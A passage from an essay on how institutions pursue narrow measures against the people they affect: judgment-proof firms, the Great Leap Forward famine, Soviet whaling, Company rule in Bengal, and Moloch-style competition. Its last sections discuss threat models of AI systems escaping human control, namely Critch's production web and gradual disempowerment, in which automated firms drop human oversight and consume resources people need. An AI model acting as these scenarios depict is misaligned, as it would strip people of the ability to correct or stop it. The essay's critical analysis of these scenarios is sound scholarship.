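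Larger fines are one remedy, but they also give a company more reason to hide what it knows. Shapira and Zingales prefer measures that bring information out sooner, such as paying employees a share of the penalty if they report pollution. They also want courts to add compound interest to damages, starting from the time of the harm. If that interest matched the company's discount rate, it would gain nothing by delaying payment. A company could still hope that nobody would ever find out, or pay out its profits to shareholders before it had to pay damages.

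### When the damage is larger than the company

DuPont could afford its penalties, but a smaller company might cause more harm than it could ever pay for. Even if it were sure to be caught and judged immediately, the penalty would not deter it enough, because a court cannot collect money the company doesn't have. Lawyers call such people and firms judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses their position.

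Suppose a firm worth $100 million runs a plant with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A safety system that would remove the danger costs $2 million. The system would spare the public $100 million in expected harm, but the firm would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, so it doesn't buy the system.

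The victims cannot claim the owners' other wealth, because limited liability means that owners of a corporation can lose no more than they invested, however much harm it does. Even if the firm belongs to a billionaire, the victims get at most $100 million between them. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in an airline if they could lose their homes over one crash. But it also means that the owners keep all the profit in the ninety-nine cases where nothing happens and bear only a hundredth of the loss in the one case where the harm occurs.

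Shavell shows that this distorts two decisions. The firm may build a plant that nobody should build, since it counts only a small part of the danger, and it may then take too little care in running it. If x is what it spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y what the firm owns, society would want the firm to minimise

x + p(x)h

but the firm minimises

x + p(x)y

If y is $100 million and h is $10 billion, the firm stops spending on safety when one more dollar would still prevent $100 of expected harm.

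The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the engineer has a cheaper system, costing $800,000, that would halve the danger, and the courts would accept it as proper care. Under strict liability, the system would cut the firm's expected payment from $1 million to $500,000, so the firm would not buy it. Under the negligence rule, a firm that installs the system owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it would save the whole $1 million and buy the system. But the firm still would not spend $2 million, and it would have no reason to count the remaining danger when deciding whether to build the plant.

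A firm can also make itself judgment-proof by putting its most dangerous plant in a small subsidiary, or by borrowing against its property so that lenders have first claim on it. In 2015 DuPont moved the business that had handled PFOA into a new company, Chemours. The judge in the residents' case made clear that this would not necessarily protect DuPont. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for the move, but they point out that DuPont afterwards referred journalists' questions to Chemours.

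### Insurance, asset requirements and personal liability

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the plant would cost about $100 million at a fair price, and 99 cents of every dollar would pay for losses that the firm would never bear. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about its average outcome will buy no cover. One that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if it has enough assets to protect.

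The law can require firms to buy liability insurance, as it does for drivers. This works very well if the insurer can check for the safety system. The premium would be $100 million without the system and close to nothing with it, so the firm spends the $2 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives a smaller example. Someone with $100,000 and no insurance gains $100 by cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. If he has to carry $500,000 of insurance and his insurer can see how careful he is, the same improvement saves him $500 in premiums.

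But an insurer can inspect a valve more easily than it can judge how well a firm trains the night shift. If the insurer can't see how much care the firm takes, it won't lower the premium when the firm takes more. A fully insured firm then has nothing to lose from an accident, and it may take less care than it did uninsured, when it could lose everything it had. Paying the premium also leaves the firm with less to lose. And compulsory insurance only works if the insurer can pay, so covering a $10 billion accident requires an insurer, or a group of them, with $10 billion to spare.

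Governments can instead require firms to have a minimum amount of assets before they start operating. Unlike insurance, this doesn't risk making firms less careful, so Shavell finds that it may be the better rule where insurers cannot observe what firms do. But it excludes firms that lack the assets, however useful they are. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage but have an expected harm of only $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected harm. The best requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm, since a firm that could pay for almost all of it already has almost the right incentive to be careful.

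Safety regulation does not rely on financial incentives. An inspector can order the firm to install the $2 million system or close. But the inspector has to know that the system exists and that the plant needs it, and the EPA lacked that kind of knowledge about PFOA for decades. Also, a firm that obeys the rules pays nothing for the danger that remains, so there may still be too many such plants.

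The remaining approach is to extend liability to the firm's owners and managers. Courts can make a parent company or a shareholder pay, which helps if they have money and some control over the plant. Lawmakers can make managers personally liable. Suppose the firm's chief executive owns 1 per cent of its shares and has $5 million in other assets. The $2 million system would cost her $20,000 through her shares. An accident would wipe out those shares, worth $1 million, so the system would save her an expected $10,000, and she would refuse it as the firm did. If she could also lose her other $5 million, the system would save her another expected $50,000, and she would install it.

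This works even though her wealth is tiny compared with the harm, because the company pays for most of the precaution while she bears the whole penalty herself. It stops working if the company promises to reimburse her or buys her insurance. Prison is harder to insure against, and Shavell notes that it can deter people whom the threat of losing their assets would not, though it is costly to impose. Both threats are weaker when the harm takes thirty years to appear, because the managers responsible may be retired or dead. Prosecutors would also have to prove what each manager knew. At DuPont that knowledge was scattered among toxicologists, lawyers and the heads of business units, and the chief executive whom Bilott questioned under oath seems not to have known the worst of it.

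## Institutions that seek political power

The harm DuPont did to its neighbours might come from any narrow goal that a powerful institution pursues, with profit only the most familiar example. A ministry that runs a chemical plant has no shareholders to please, so its plant should do less harm than DuPont's if profit is the explanation. But the people who run the ministry want to keep their posts, and their superiors judge them by figures that leave a great deal out.

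### Staying in office as a goal

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, gives a general account of such behaviour. Their selectorate theory assumes that leaders want, above all, to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has, or could have, a say in who rules. A leader needs the support of only some of them, called the winning coalition, which may be about half the voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship. Leaders can reward supporters with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, or with private rewards, such as cash and jobs, which go only to the coalition.

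Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend in a country of one million people. Clean water for everyone would cost all of it and be worth $200 to each person, or $200 million in all. If he needs 1,000 generals and officials to stay in power, he can give each of them $100,000 instead, which they will much prefer to the water. If he needs 600,000 voters, the same money comes to only $167 each, so water is the better offer. In general, if a public good costs C and is worth b to each person, supporters prefer it to cash when the leader needs more than C/b of them, which here is 500,000.

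A leader can also keep a small coalition cheaply if many people could replace its members. Suppose the 1,000 supporters come from a party of 10,000. A supporter who helps a rival into power has perhaps one chance in ten of a lasting place in the new coalition, so the rival's promise of $100,000 a year is worth only about $10,000 a year to that supporter. Unless the rival can pay a lot up front, the present leader can keep each supporter for far less than $100,000 a year and spend the rest however he likes, including on grand projects.

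The leader in this example need not be cruel. If he spent the money on water out of kindness, the generals would have a reason to replace him with someone who paid them. He is like the drug company that develops a cure for baldness because fever patients can't pay, except that his incentive is to serve people according to how much they help him stay in office.

It is less certain that coalition size has this effect. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that countries with larger coalitions provided more public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone replied in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the tests did not properly separate coalition size from the other features of democracy. When they controlled for democracy directly, most of the findings disappeared. Bueno de Mesquita's team then ran new tests that, in their view, upheld the main claims. Coalition size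 and democracy are hard to separate partly because the team's index of coalition size comes from much the same ratings that scholars use to score democracy. Countries with large coalitions also tend to have independent courts and newspapers, and any of the three could be what protects people.

### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and factory output quickly. By then the state controlled the production and distribution of food. Farmers ate in communal kitchens and were not free to store grain at home, sell it or move away. After each autumn harvest the state took a share of the grain to feed the cities, to export and to keep in reserve. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million, nearly all in the countryside.

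The 1959 harvest was poor, but Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that it left enough food in the countryside to prevent mass starvation. After the state took its share, about 2,329 calories a day remained for each rural person. They estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. The 804 figure is very low for people working through a winter, but the estimated supply exceeded both. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others.

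Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher where farms produced more food per person, but only during the famine. This is the opposite of what one would expect. They estimated production in 19 provinces from weather, land and rural population, because officials had exaggerated harvests. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties by counting the survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census, since a severe famine leaves fewer survivors among people born around that time.

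Their explanation is that the state set each area's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. The quota stayed the same when the harvest fell short. In this invented example, planners expect to leave each person 250 kilograms of grain for the year, but both harvests are 40 per cent smaller than expected.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive county | Poor county |
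|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Quota, set in advance | 250 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 300 | 180 |
| Left to eat | 50 | 130 |

People in the productive county get about 490 calories a day and those in the poor county about 1,280. If the counties had equal populations and shared the remaining food, everyone would get about 880, just above the level that Meng and colleagues consider necessary for survival. They calculate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

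Researchers still dispute how much food there was on average. In *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, He and Wu (2025) collected county records in which average grain left per person fell below 165 kilograms a year during the famine, compared with the 237 kilograms behind Meng and colleagues' figure. At the conversion rate Meng and colleagues use, 165 kilograms a year is about 1,600 calories a day. If the county records are right, the countryside as a whole was hungry, and uneven quotas determined where hunger led to mass death.

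Local officials could see that people were starving, but many had claimed enormous harvests. According to figures that He and Wu cite, official statistics overstated national grain output by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959. The state demanded 80 to 90 per cent of any reported surplus. A county with a surplus of 100 tons that reported 200 would owe at least 160 tons, and would have to take 60 of them from the grain its people needed to eat. Officials accused farmers of hiding grain and searched their homes.

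The best-known explanation of this zeal is ambition. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternate members had much to gain from promotion. Full members had less to gain, because the next rank up was the Politburo, which was almost closed to newcomers. According to a post quoted in Farley (2011), *Displays of Loyalty…*, the Politburo had about twenty members, most of them veterans of the revolution, and was the highest level of the "winning coalition". Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher and about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They attributed 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate to rank alone.

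Those numbers are no longer safe to use. The journal that published them, the American Political Science Review, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and found a gap in grain procurement three times the overall average. The journal cites it as one of two articles that discuss the problems with the original.

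He and Wu studied fear instead of ambition. In 1957 the party had begun a purge of alleged "rightists", many of them officials, and people were often given that label for criticising the grain policy. The purge had an average of 180 victims per county in the roughly 1,400 counties with records. He and Wu compared each county's grain losses and deaths before and during the Leap. Their model implies that a county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to be left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person. The same difference in victims would raise the average death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.

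That is a small part of the famine, and Meng and colleagues likewise found that a combined measure of provinces' political zeal explained very little. But both comparisons measure only differences between places, so if the purge frightened officials everywhere, they would miss the nationwide effect. The quotas probably caused most of the deaths, and frightened or ambitious officials had little reason to tell Beijing that the quotas were too high.

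The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending grain to the countryside, including some 30 million tons from reserves. Farmers made up about 80 per cent of the population, and the party regarded them as its base, but they could not remove anyone from office. Mao led the party until his death in 1976.

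### Whales killed to meet a plan

The Soviet Union joined the new international whaling treaty in 1946 and broke it for about three decades. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* uses formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, 178,726 of them unreported. Its counts by region show how the fleets hid their catches of protected and depleted species.

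| | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, all species | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| North Pacific, all species | 169,615 | 194,177 |
| North Pacific right whales | 11 | 681 |

The fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales. A later estimate put the number of right whales surviving in the eastern North Pacific at about 30.

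In Clark's model, an owner wipes out whales because the money from selling them will grow faster invested elsewhere. Soviet officials had no such motive, and their country had little use for the catch. Alfred Berzin, a scientist who sailed with the fleets, estimated that the Soviets used barely 30 per cent of each whale, while the Japanese used 90 per cent, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*.

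*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) explains that state planners gave each Soviet whaling fleet monthly, yearly and five-year targets. Crews received a bonus of 25 per cent of their pay for meeting a target and 60 per cent for beating it by 20 per cent. Planners often based the next year's target on the last year's catch, so a large catch made the next bonus harder to earn. The factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, for example, had a target of 128,500 tons in 1961–62 and reached 141,939. The next season its target rose to 138,150 tons, and it reached 153,985.

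The ministry measured whaling mainly by the weight of the whales caught, because it used the same reporting system as for fishing. This makes sense for fish, since most of the catch ends up as food. But a whale that had rotted on the way to the factory ship still counted in full. Crews sometimes hauled such whales aboard, measured them and threw them back whole. A fleet could therefore exceed its plan while producing little of use.

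Each factory ship carried an inspector who was supposed to enforce the treaty, but he worked for the same ministry as the whalers. One inspector listed helping to fulfil the plan among his main duties in his report. In 1968 a fleet in the North Pacific simultaneously received a telegram objecting to its killing of undersized whales and another proposing to add 12,000 tons to its target. The inspectors issued strict warnings, and at one point the fleet caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors and captains to work together to meet the plan, Ivashchenko and Clapham report.

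From the start, Soviet scientists had opposed expanding the whaling fleet. In the mid-1960s one of them warned the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales. Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job", according to Pacific Standard. The people who could remove him were his winning coalition. Captains also had reason to fear their superiors. In 1938 the secret police arrested Aleksandr Dudnik, a celebrated whaling captain, after his fleet missed its targets.

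The fleets did not have to make a profit to keep sailing, and it is hard to say whether the industry lost money. Jones (2022), in *The Soviet Union hunted whales to the brink of extinction*, doubts that it was ever profitable. An older calculation found that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it, but Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that this calculation used the falsified catch figures. Internal reports suggest that the large new fleets made a "profit" until the end of the 1960s, though the state set the prices used to calculate it.

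Jones recounts that by the mid-1950s even experienced private whalers admitted that large whales were becoming too scarce to hunt profitably, and every whaling nation except Japan was beginning to consider stopping. But in 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would build seven more factory ships, and it built five. Private crews stop when the catch no longer covers their costs, while a fleet that works to a target can continue as long as the state funds it.

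Private companies had nevertheless done much of the damage before the Soviet expansion began. Even in 1964, the worst year on record, fleets from other countries killed about 60 per cent of the 91,783 whales taken. Money also motivated the Soviet industry. The state had removed the owner's profit, but crews were among the best-paid workers in the country and hunted for bonuses tied to a badly chosen measure.

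### A company that ruled Bengal

The East India Company sought both profit and political power. It was a trading corporation with shareholders in London, and by the 1760s it also had an army that had defeated the rulers of Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which it could then use to buy Indian goods for export.

After a poor harvest in 1768, the rains failed in 1769 and famine followed in 1770. Historians generally agree that drought started the famine and that the Company made it worse by continuing to collect revenue. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet the net revenue for 1771 was higher than that of 1768. In his words, it had been "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was to charge surviving villagers for the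 taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. W. W. Hunter, a British official who later went through the records for *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), calculated that the Company had waived less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the famine year and added 10 per cent for the next.

The number of deaths is much less certain. Hastings's estimate of a third, the source of the often repeated figure of ten million, was an impression rather than a count. Rajat Datta, a historian of rural Bengal, has argued for a far lower toll, partly because the famine was severe in some districts and mild in others. Historians also disagree about how to divide the blame. Contemporaries accused the Company's employees of buying up rice and selling it at famine prices, but it is hard to establish how common this was. Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian, gives more weight to the weather and to the divided government,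 in which the Company received the revenue while officials of the Nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler, ran much of the administration. Earlier rulers had also taxed heavily, and nobody can be sure that they would have forgiven more of the tax.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that he thought the drought need only have caused a shortage, and that restrictions Company employees placed on the rice trade had perhaps helped turn it into a famine. He called government by a company of merchants "perhaps, the worst of all governments". A king who expects to keep a country has some reason to want it to prosper, because his revenue depends on it. The Company's officials had, in Clark's terms, a very high discount rate. They wanted to make a fortune and go home, and Smith observed that once they had left, an earthquake could swallow the country without affecting their interests.

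Bengal is therefore poor evidence that the pursuit of profit alone leads to famine, because a merchant without an army can't tax the survivors of a drought for their dead neighbours' land. But it also doesn't show that the state alone was to blame, since the Company used its powers as a ruler to make money for its shareholders and employees.

### Whether the fault lies in money

These three cases show that institutions can cause such harm without seeking profit. In each, officials pursued a figure that was easy to record, such as grain delivered, tons of whale or rupees collected. Those who suffered could do little to change the figure or punish the people who relied on it, and DuPont's neighbours were in much the same position. Both the Soviet ministry and DuPont collected their scientists' findings, kept them secret and carried on.

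The race to catch up with richer capitalist countries may have encouraged these Chinese and Soviet projects, and someone who blames capital could point to it, but rivalry between states is different from the pursuit of profit. China exported grain in return for industrial equipment, and Soviet officials wanted the world's largest factory ships to show that communism was superior. However, grain exports were only about 2 per cent of China's production in the late 1950s, and the whaling fleets, which produced so much waste, did little for Soviet industry.

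Prices and bankruptcy restrain private companies, but they did not restrain these governments. No one would have paid a Norwegian company for a rotten whale, and a company that kept hunting at a loss would have run out of money. Both restraints discourage waste, but neither prevents harm that is profitable, as it was at DuPont. They can also fail when a company becomes important enough to the state. The East India Company could not pay its debts in 1772, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year in return for more control over the company.

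The ability to leave makes a larger difference. Workers can usually leave a company, and customers can often buy from another one. Chinese farmers had no other employer, no other source of food and no right to move, so a mistake in one quota could kill them. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60 per cent of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in non-market economies. This is strong evidence against the idea that capital is uniquely dangerous, but it covers only famines, and companies do much of their harm in other ways, such as through pollution and tobacco. Governments can also command weapons on a scale that no company can, including nuclear arsenals.

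Elections and a free press can restrain governments and companies alike. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not occur in working democracies, because a government that faces voters and newspapers is under too much pressure to ignore one. Slow or distant harm is easier to hide than starvation, which reporters can see if they are free to travel. The United States had elections and a free press throughout the half-century in which DuPont released PFOA. The true Soviet whale catches began to come out only in 1993, when a Russian scientist disclosed them.

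These cases weaken the claims that profit is the source of the problem and that public ownership would solve it. They don't excuse profitable harm, and because all three are notorious disasters, they can't show how often governments do worse than companies. The same charge applies to any institution that rewards its staff for a narrow measure and has power over people who can't leave or hold it to account. If the American government had owned DuPont's plant and judged its managers by tons of Teflon, the managers would still have had a reason to hide the 1984 water tests. Residents would have been safer only if someone outside the plant had been able to see the results and stop production.

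## Competition as an optimiser with nobody in charge

Despite the pressure they were under, DuPont's managers could have stopped using PFOA, and the Soviet fisheries minister could have asked for smaller catches. Some writers think such decisions matter less than they seem to, because competition removes the people who decide differently. On this view, the misaligned optimiser is the economy as a whole.

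### The Moloch argument

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names the problem after a god of child sacrifice in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Suppose people are competing over one thing, such as profit, and somebody finds a way to get ahead by giving up something else that all of them value. Those who make this sacrifice eventually drive out those who refuse. Once everyone left has made it, nobody has an advantage and they have all lost something they valued. They would be better off if they had all refused, but none of them could safely refuse alone.

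In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay. In one, fishermen fail to use filters that would benefit them all, because they can't punish those who go without. Critics often read Ginsberg's Moloch as capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of it but didn't quite fit, and some of his examples, such as arms races, don't involve a market.

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, run boat trips on the same lake. Each would earn £100,000 a year before safety costs. Maintaining its boats properly costs a company £30,000 a year. A company that skips maintenance has more accidents, which frighten tourists away from the lake and cost each of the two companies £20,000 a year in lost trade.

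| | Birch pays for safety | Birch does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ash pays for safety | Ash £70,000, Birch £70,000 | Ash £50,000, Birch £80,000 |
| Ash does not pay | Ash £80,000, Birch £50,000 | Ash £60,000, Birch £60,000 |

Whatever Birch does, Ash earns £10,000 more by not paying, and the same is true of Birch. So neither pays, and each earns £60,000, when each would have earned £70,000 if both had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The passengers, whose injuries don't appear in the table, probably lose the most.

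So far, though, competition has not put anyone out of business. A careful owner with a careless rival still makes £50,000 a year and can carry on for years. If each company earned only £40,000 before safety costs, she would lose £10,000 a year and have to close, while her rival made £20,000. The harsher part of Alexander's argument, that scrupulous companies die out, therefore applies mainly where margins are thin, as with the selection Alchian described.

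### When competition protects people

Competition also punishes waste and abuse. Suppose tourists could tell which boats were badly maintained, and moved £15,000 worth of trade from a careless company to a careful one. If Birch pays for safety, Ash now earns £70,000 by paying too and £65,000 by not paying. If Birch doesn't pay, the figures are £65,000 and £60,000. Each company earns more by paying, whatever the other does, so both would maintain their boats without any rule. The nursing homes that private equity bought in competitive markets spent more on nursing staff, perhaps for a similar reason. Competition tends to destroy things that customers can't see or that belong to people who aren't customers.

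Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that niceness would win if people were only 95 per cent selfish. Whether that holds in the boat example depends on what the owners care about. Not paying gains Ash £10,000 and costs Birch £20,000, so Ash's owner would have to value Birch's profits at half her own to change her mind. But suppose careless maintenance also does £300,000 of expected harm to passengers each year. An owner who gave that harm a weight of 5 per cent would count it as £15,000 and pay for safety. A little kindness can therefore be enough to change an owner's decision when the harm is large and the saving small, provided that margins are wide enough for kind owners to stay in business.

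The owners could also agree to be careful. Each could promise to pay for safety only as long as the other does. If they can check on each other, an owner who cheats gains £10,000 in the first year and loses £10,000 in every later year. Or the local council could fine careless companies £15,000, a rule that both owners should welcome. Such agreements have worked on a larger scale. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries whose chemical companies competed phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, although by then hunters had killed most of the large whales.

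Agreement is possible in these cases because everyone wants to escape. Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate them well enough from a harder problem, in which some competitors' values give them an inherent advantage. He imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Two ordinary rivals racing to settle the galaxy would both prefer to go slower and waste less. A locust would refuse to slow down because it likes burning through a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Ordinary companies differ from locusts because their owners want money to spend on other things.

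### Selection and planning

A planner can reject an idea before anyone tries it, but selection works only after some firm has tried the idea and thrived or failed, so harm that is still years away has no effect on it. If a cheap boat paint will poison a lake in twenty years, the companies that use it will do better than their rivals until then.

Selection sometimes has an effect similar to deception, though it cannot plot or deceive anyone. Suppose inspectors check the boats only in June. A cunning owner might do all her repairs in May. But even if no owner is cunning, the companies that happen to repair their boats in May will pass and stay in business, and after some years most of the boats on the lake will be safe only in June.

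Nobody plans competition, so there is nobody to negotiate with. The residents near DuPont's plant could sue the company, and shareholders can dismiss a chief executive. But if a court closes one careless boat company, another can take over its customers and will face the same temptation to be careless. People can change how competition works only by changing the conditions under which firms survive, as the council's fine does.

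The firms that competition selects among are run by people who can plan, so they can resist such a change. The boat companies would gain from the fine, but when a rule protects only outsiders, companies have a reason to fight it and can hire lobbyists. This makes an economy harder to correct than a purely blind selection process, in which nothing could resist the change.

### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, looked for processes that tend to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading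 that friend alone.

Critch, who works on AI safety, applied the idea in a story about automated companies. It begins with software that studies a company's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling quarrels between employees. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same pressure, with managers handing authority to AI because refusing "courts immediate economic disadvantage", not because anyone wants to give it up.

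The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and eventually they need nothing from any other business. Critch calls this network the production web. One member develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

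Each company now roughly maximises production in its industry, though its real objectives lie in a huge set of numerical settings that nobody can interpret. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can't help, because consumers seem to be doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, none of which machines need, until nobody can survive.

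Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Companies move to countries with looser rules, which boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, because competitive pressure to produce compensates for whichever step people manage to delay.

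The story doesn't adequately explain why shareholders would not be warned. Software that did what they wanted would pay them dividends and tell them if the water was running out. Critch has replied that boards would tell the software to stop consulting them because meetings slow the company down, though each board would wish the others didn't do the same. That is plausible for routine decisions, but it is less plausible that every board would keep refusing to hear about a shortage that was going to kill its members.

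The pressure may also act more slowly than the story implies. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and both earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a tenth of its profit to people and so grows at 9 per cent. After fifty years the second company has only 39 per cent of their combined wealth, but its size and its annual payments to people have both grown 74-fold. People lose influence relative to the machines while growing far richer. They suffer only if the first company uses its wealth to outbid them for land, energy and water, or to take these by force.

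### Whether "capitalism wants" anything

An economy is no more an agent than a stock market is. People who find such stories convincing often say that capitalism wants growth or that the market is using us, but neither is literally true. Critch himself advises against treating these processes as agents. The production web can be described through its companies or through the pressure on them, and he compares these two descriptions to describing a human body through chemistry or biology.

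Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, explains that "agent-agnostic" applies when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain a result better than the particular firms in them. He would therefore ask whether an industry has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking about any one company. The metaphor can then be tested, much like the claim about Krugman's looters, by checking whether careless companies keep appearing on the lake regardless of who owns the boats.

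Even as shorthand, "an optimiser with nobody in charge" suggests a more definite goal than an economy has. For example, competition between tour boats favours safe boats when tourists can tell which ones are safe, and dangerous boats when they can't. The economy as a whole is an optimiser only to the extent that profit, or something like it, determines what survives in most markets at once.

### When institutions no longer need people

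In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from the economy to culture and the state. They think all three now serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

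Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American economic output, and pay for work has been about 60 per cent for over a century. A person can buy coffee partly because thousands of strangers work to produce it, and partly because her own work gives her money to pay them. If AI does the work more cheaply, she loses her wages and most of her influence over what the economy produces. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that teams of people and AI will compete with human workers before AI does so alone. If such teams win business while producing work that fits human values less well, the economy could begin to drift away from those values long before full automation.

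Culture depends on people to believe and repeat ideas. A harmful ideology can spread, but one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney and acting moody and sometimes hostile. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies' models now imitate the character with little prompting.

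States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives governments a reason to educate people, and it means soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In selectorate theory's terms, automated police and weapons might reduce the group a ruler needs to stay in power from a thousand generals and officials to a few dozen engineers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses would reinforce one another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy coffee. But the government would then get its money from the companies and have less need of its citizens, who would depend on it for everything.

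They compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens, though those citizens cannot vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the timing seems to matter. But Norway also still taxes its people's work, and an economy run by AI might leave little work to tax.

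Formal models do not yet settle much of this. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence of safety. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) models automation and welfare in more detail, but it leaves out tools that make workers more capable without replacing them. Its welfare measure can also stay above the chosen minimum even when people without wages stop spending and the economy shrinks as a result.

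### Whether owners and voters would keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity would lose its income. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the profit goes to their human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. He expects a few people to become extremely powerful and sees little reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would also lose control, unless the AI is misaligned. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. For example, when a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work but still protects the parent's children.

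Podcast host Rob Wiblin put the ownership objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud argues that even the owner of a perfectly loyal AI would be in a race to the bottom with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners, who began with most of the wealth but lost power to industrialists. Matthew Barnett draws the opposite lesson from the decline of the aristocracy, that a group can lose relative power peacefully without this being bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, under laws that continued to protect the aristocrats' property and lives.

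Ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, so Davidson's objection holds only while the state still answers to the owners. It also shouldn't reassure people who own no shares much, since they lose their influence whether it goes to machines or to a dozen billionaires. Davidson is probably right that power is more likely to go to the billionaires. He guesses that total disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

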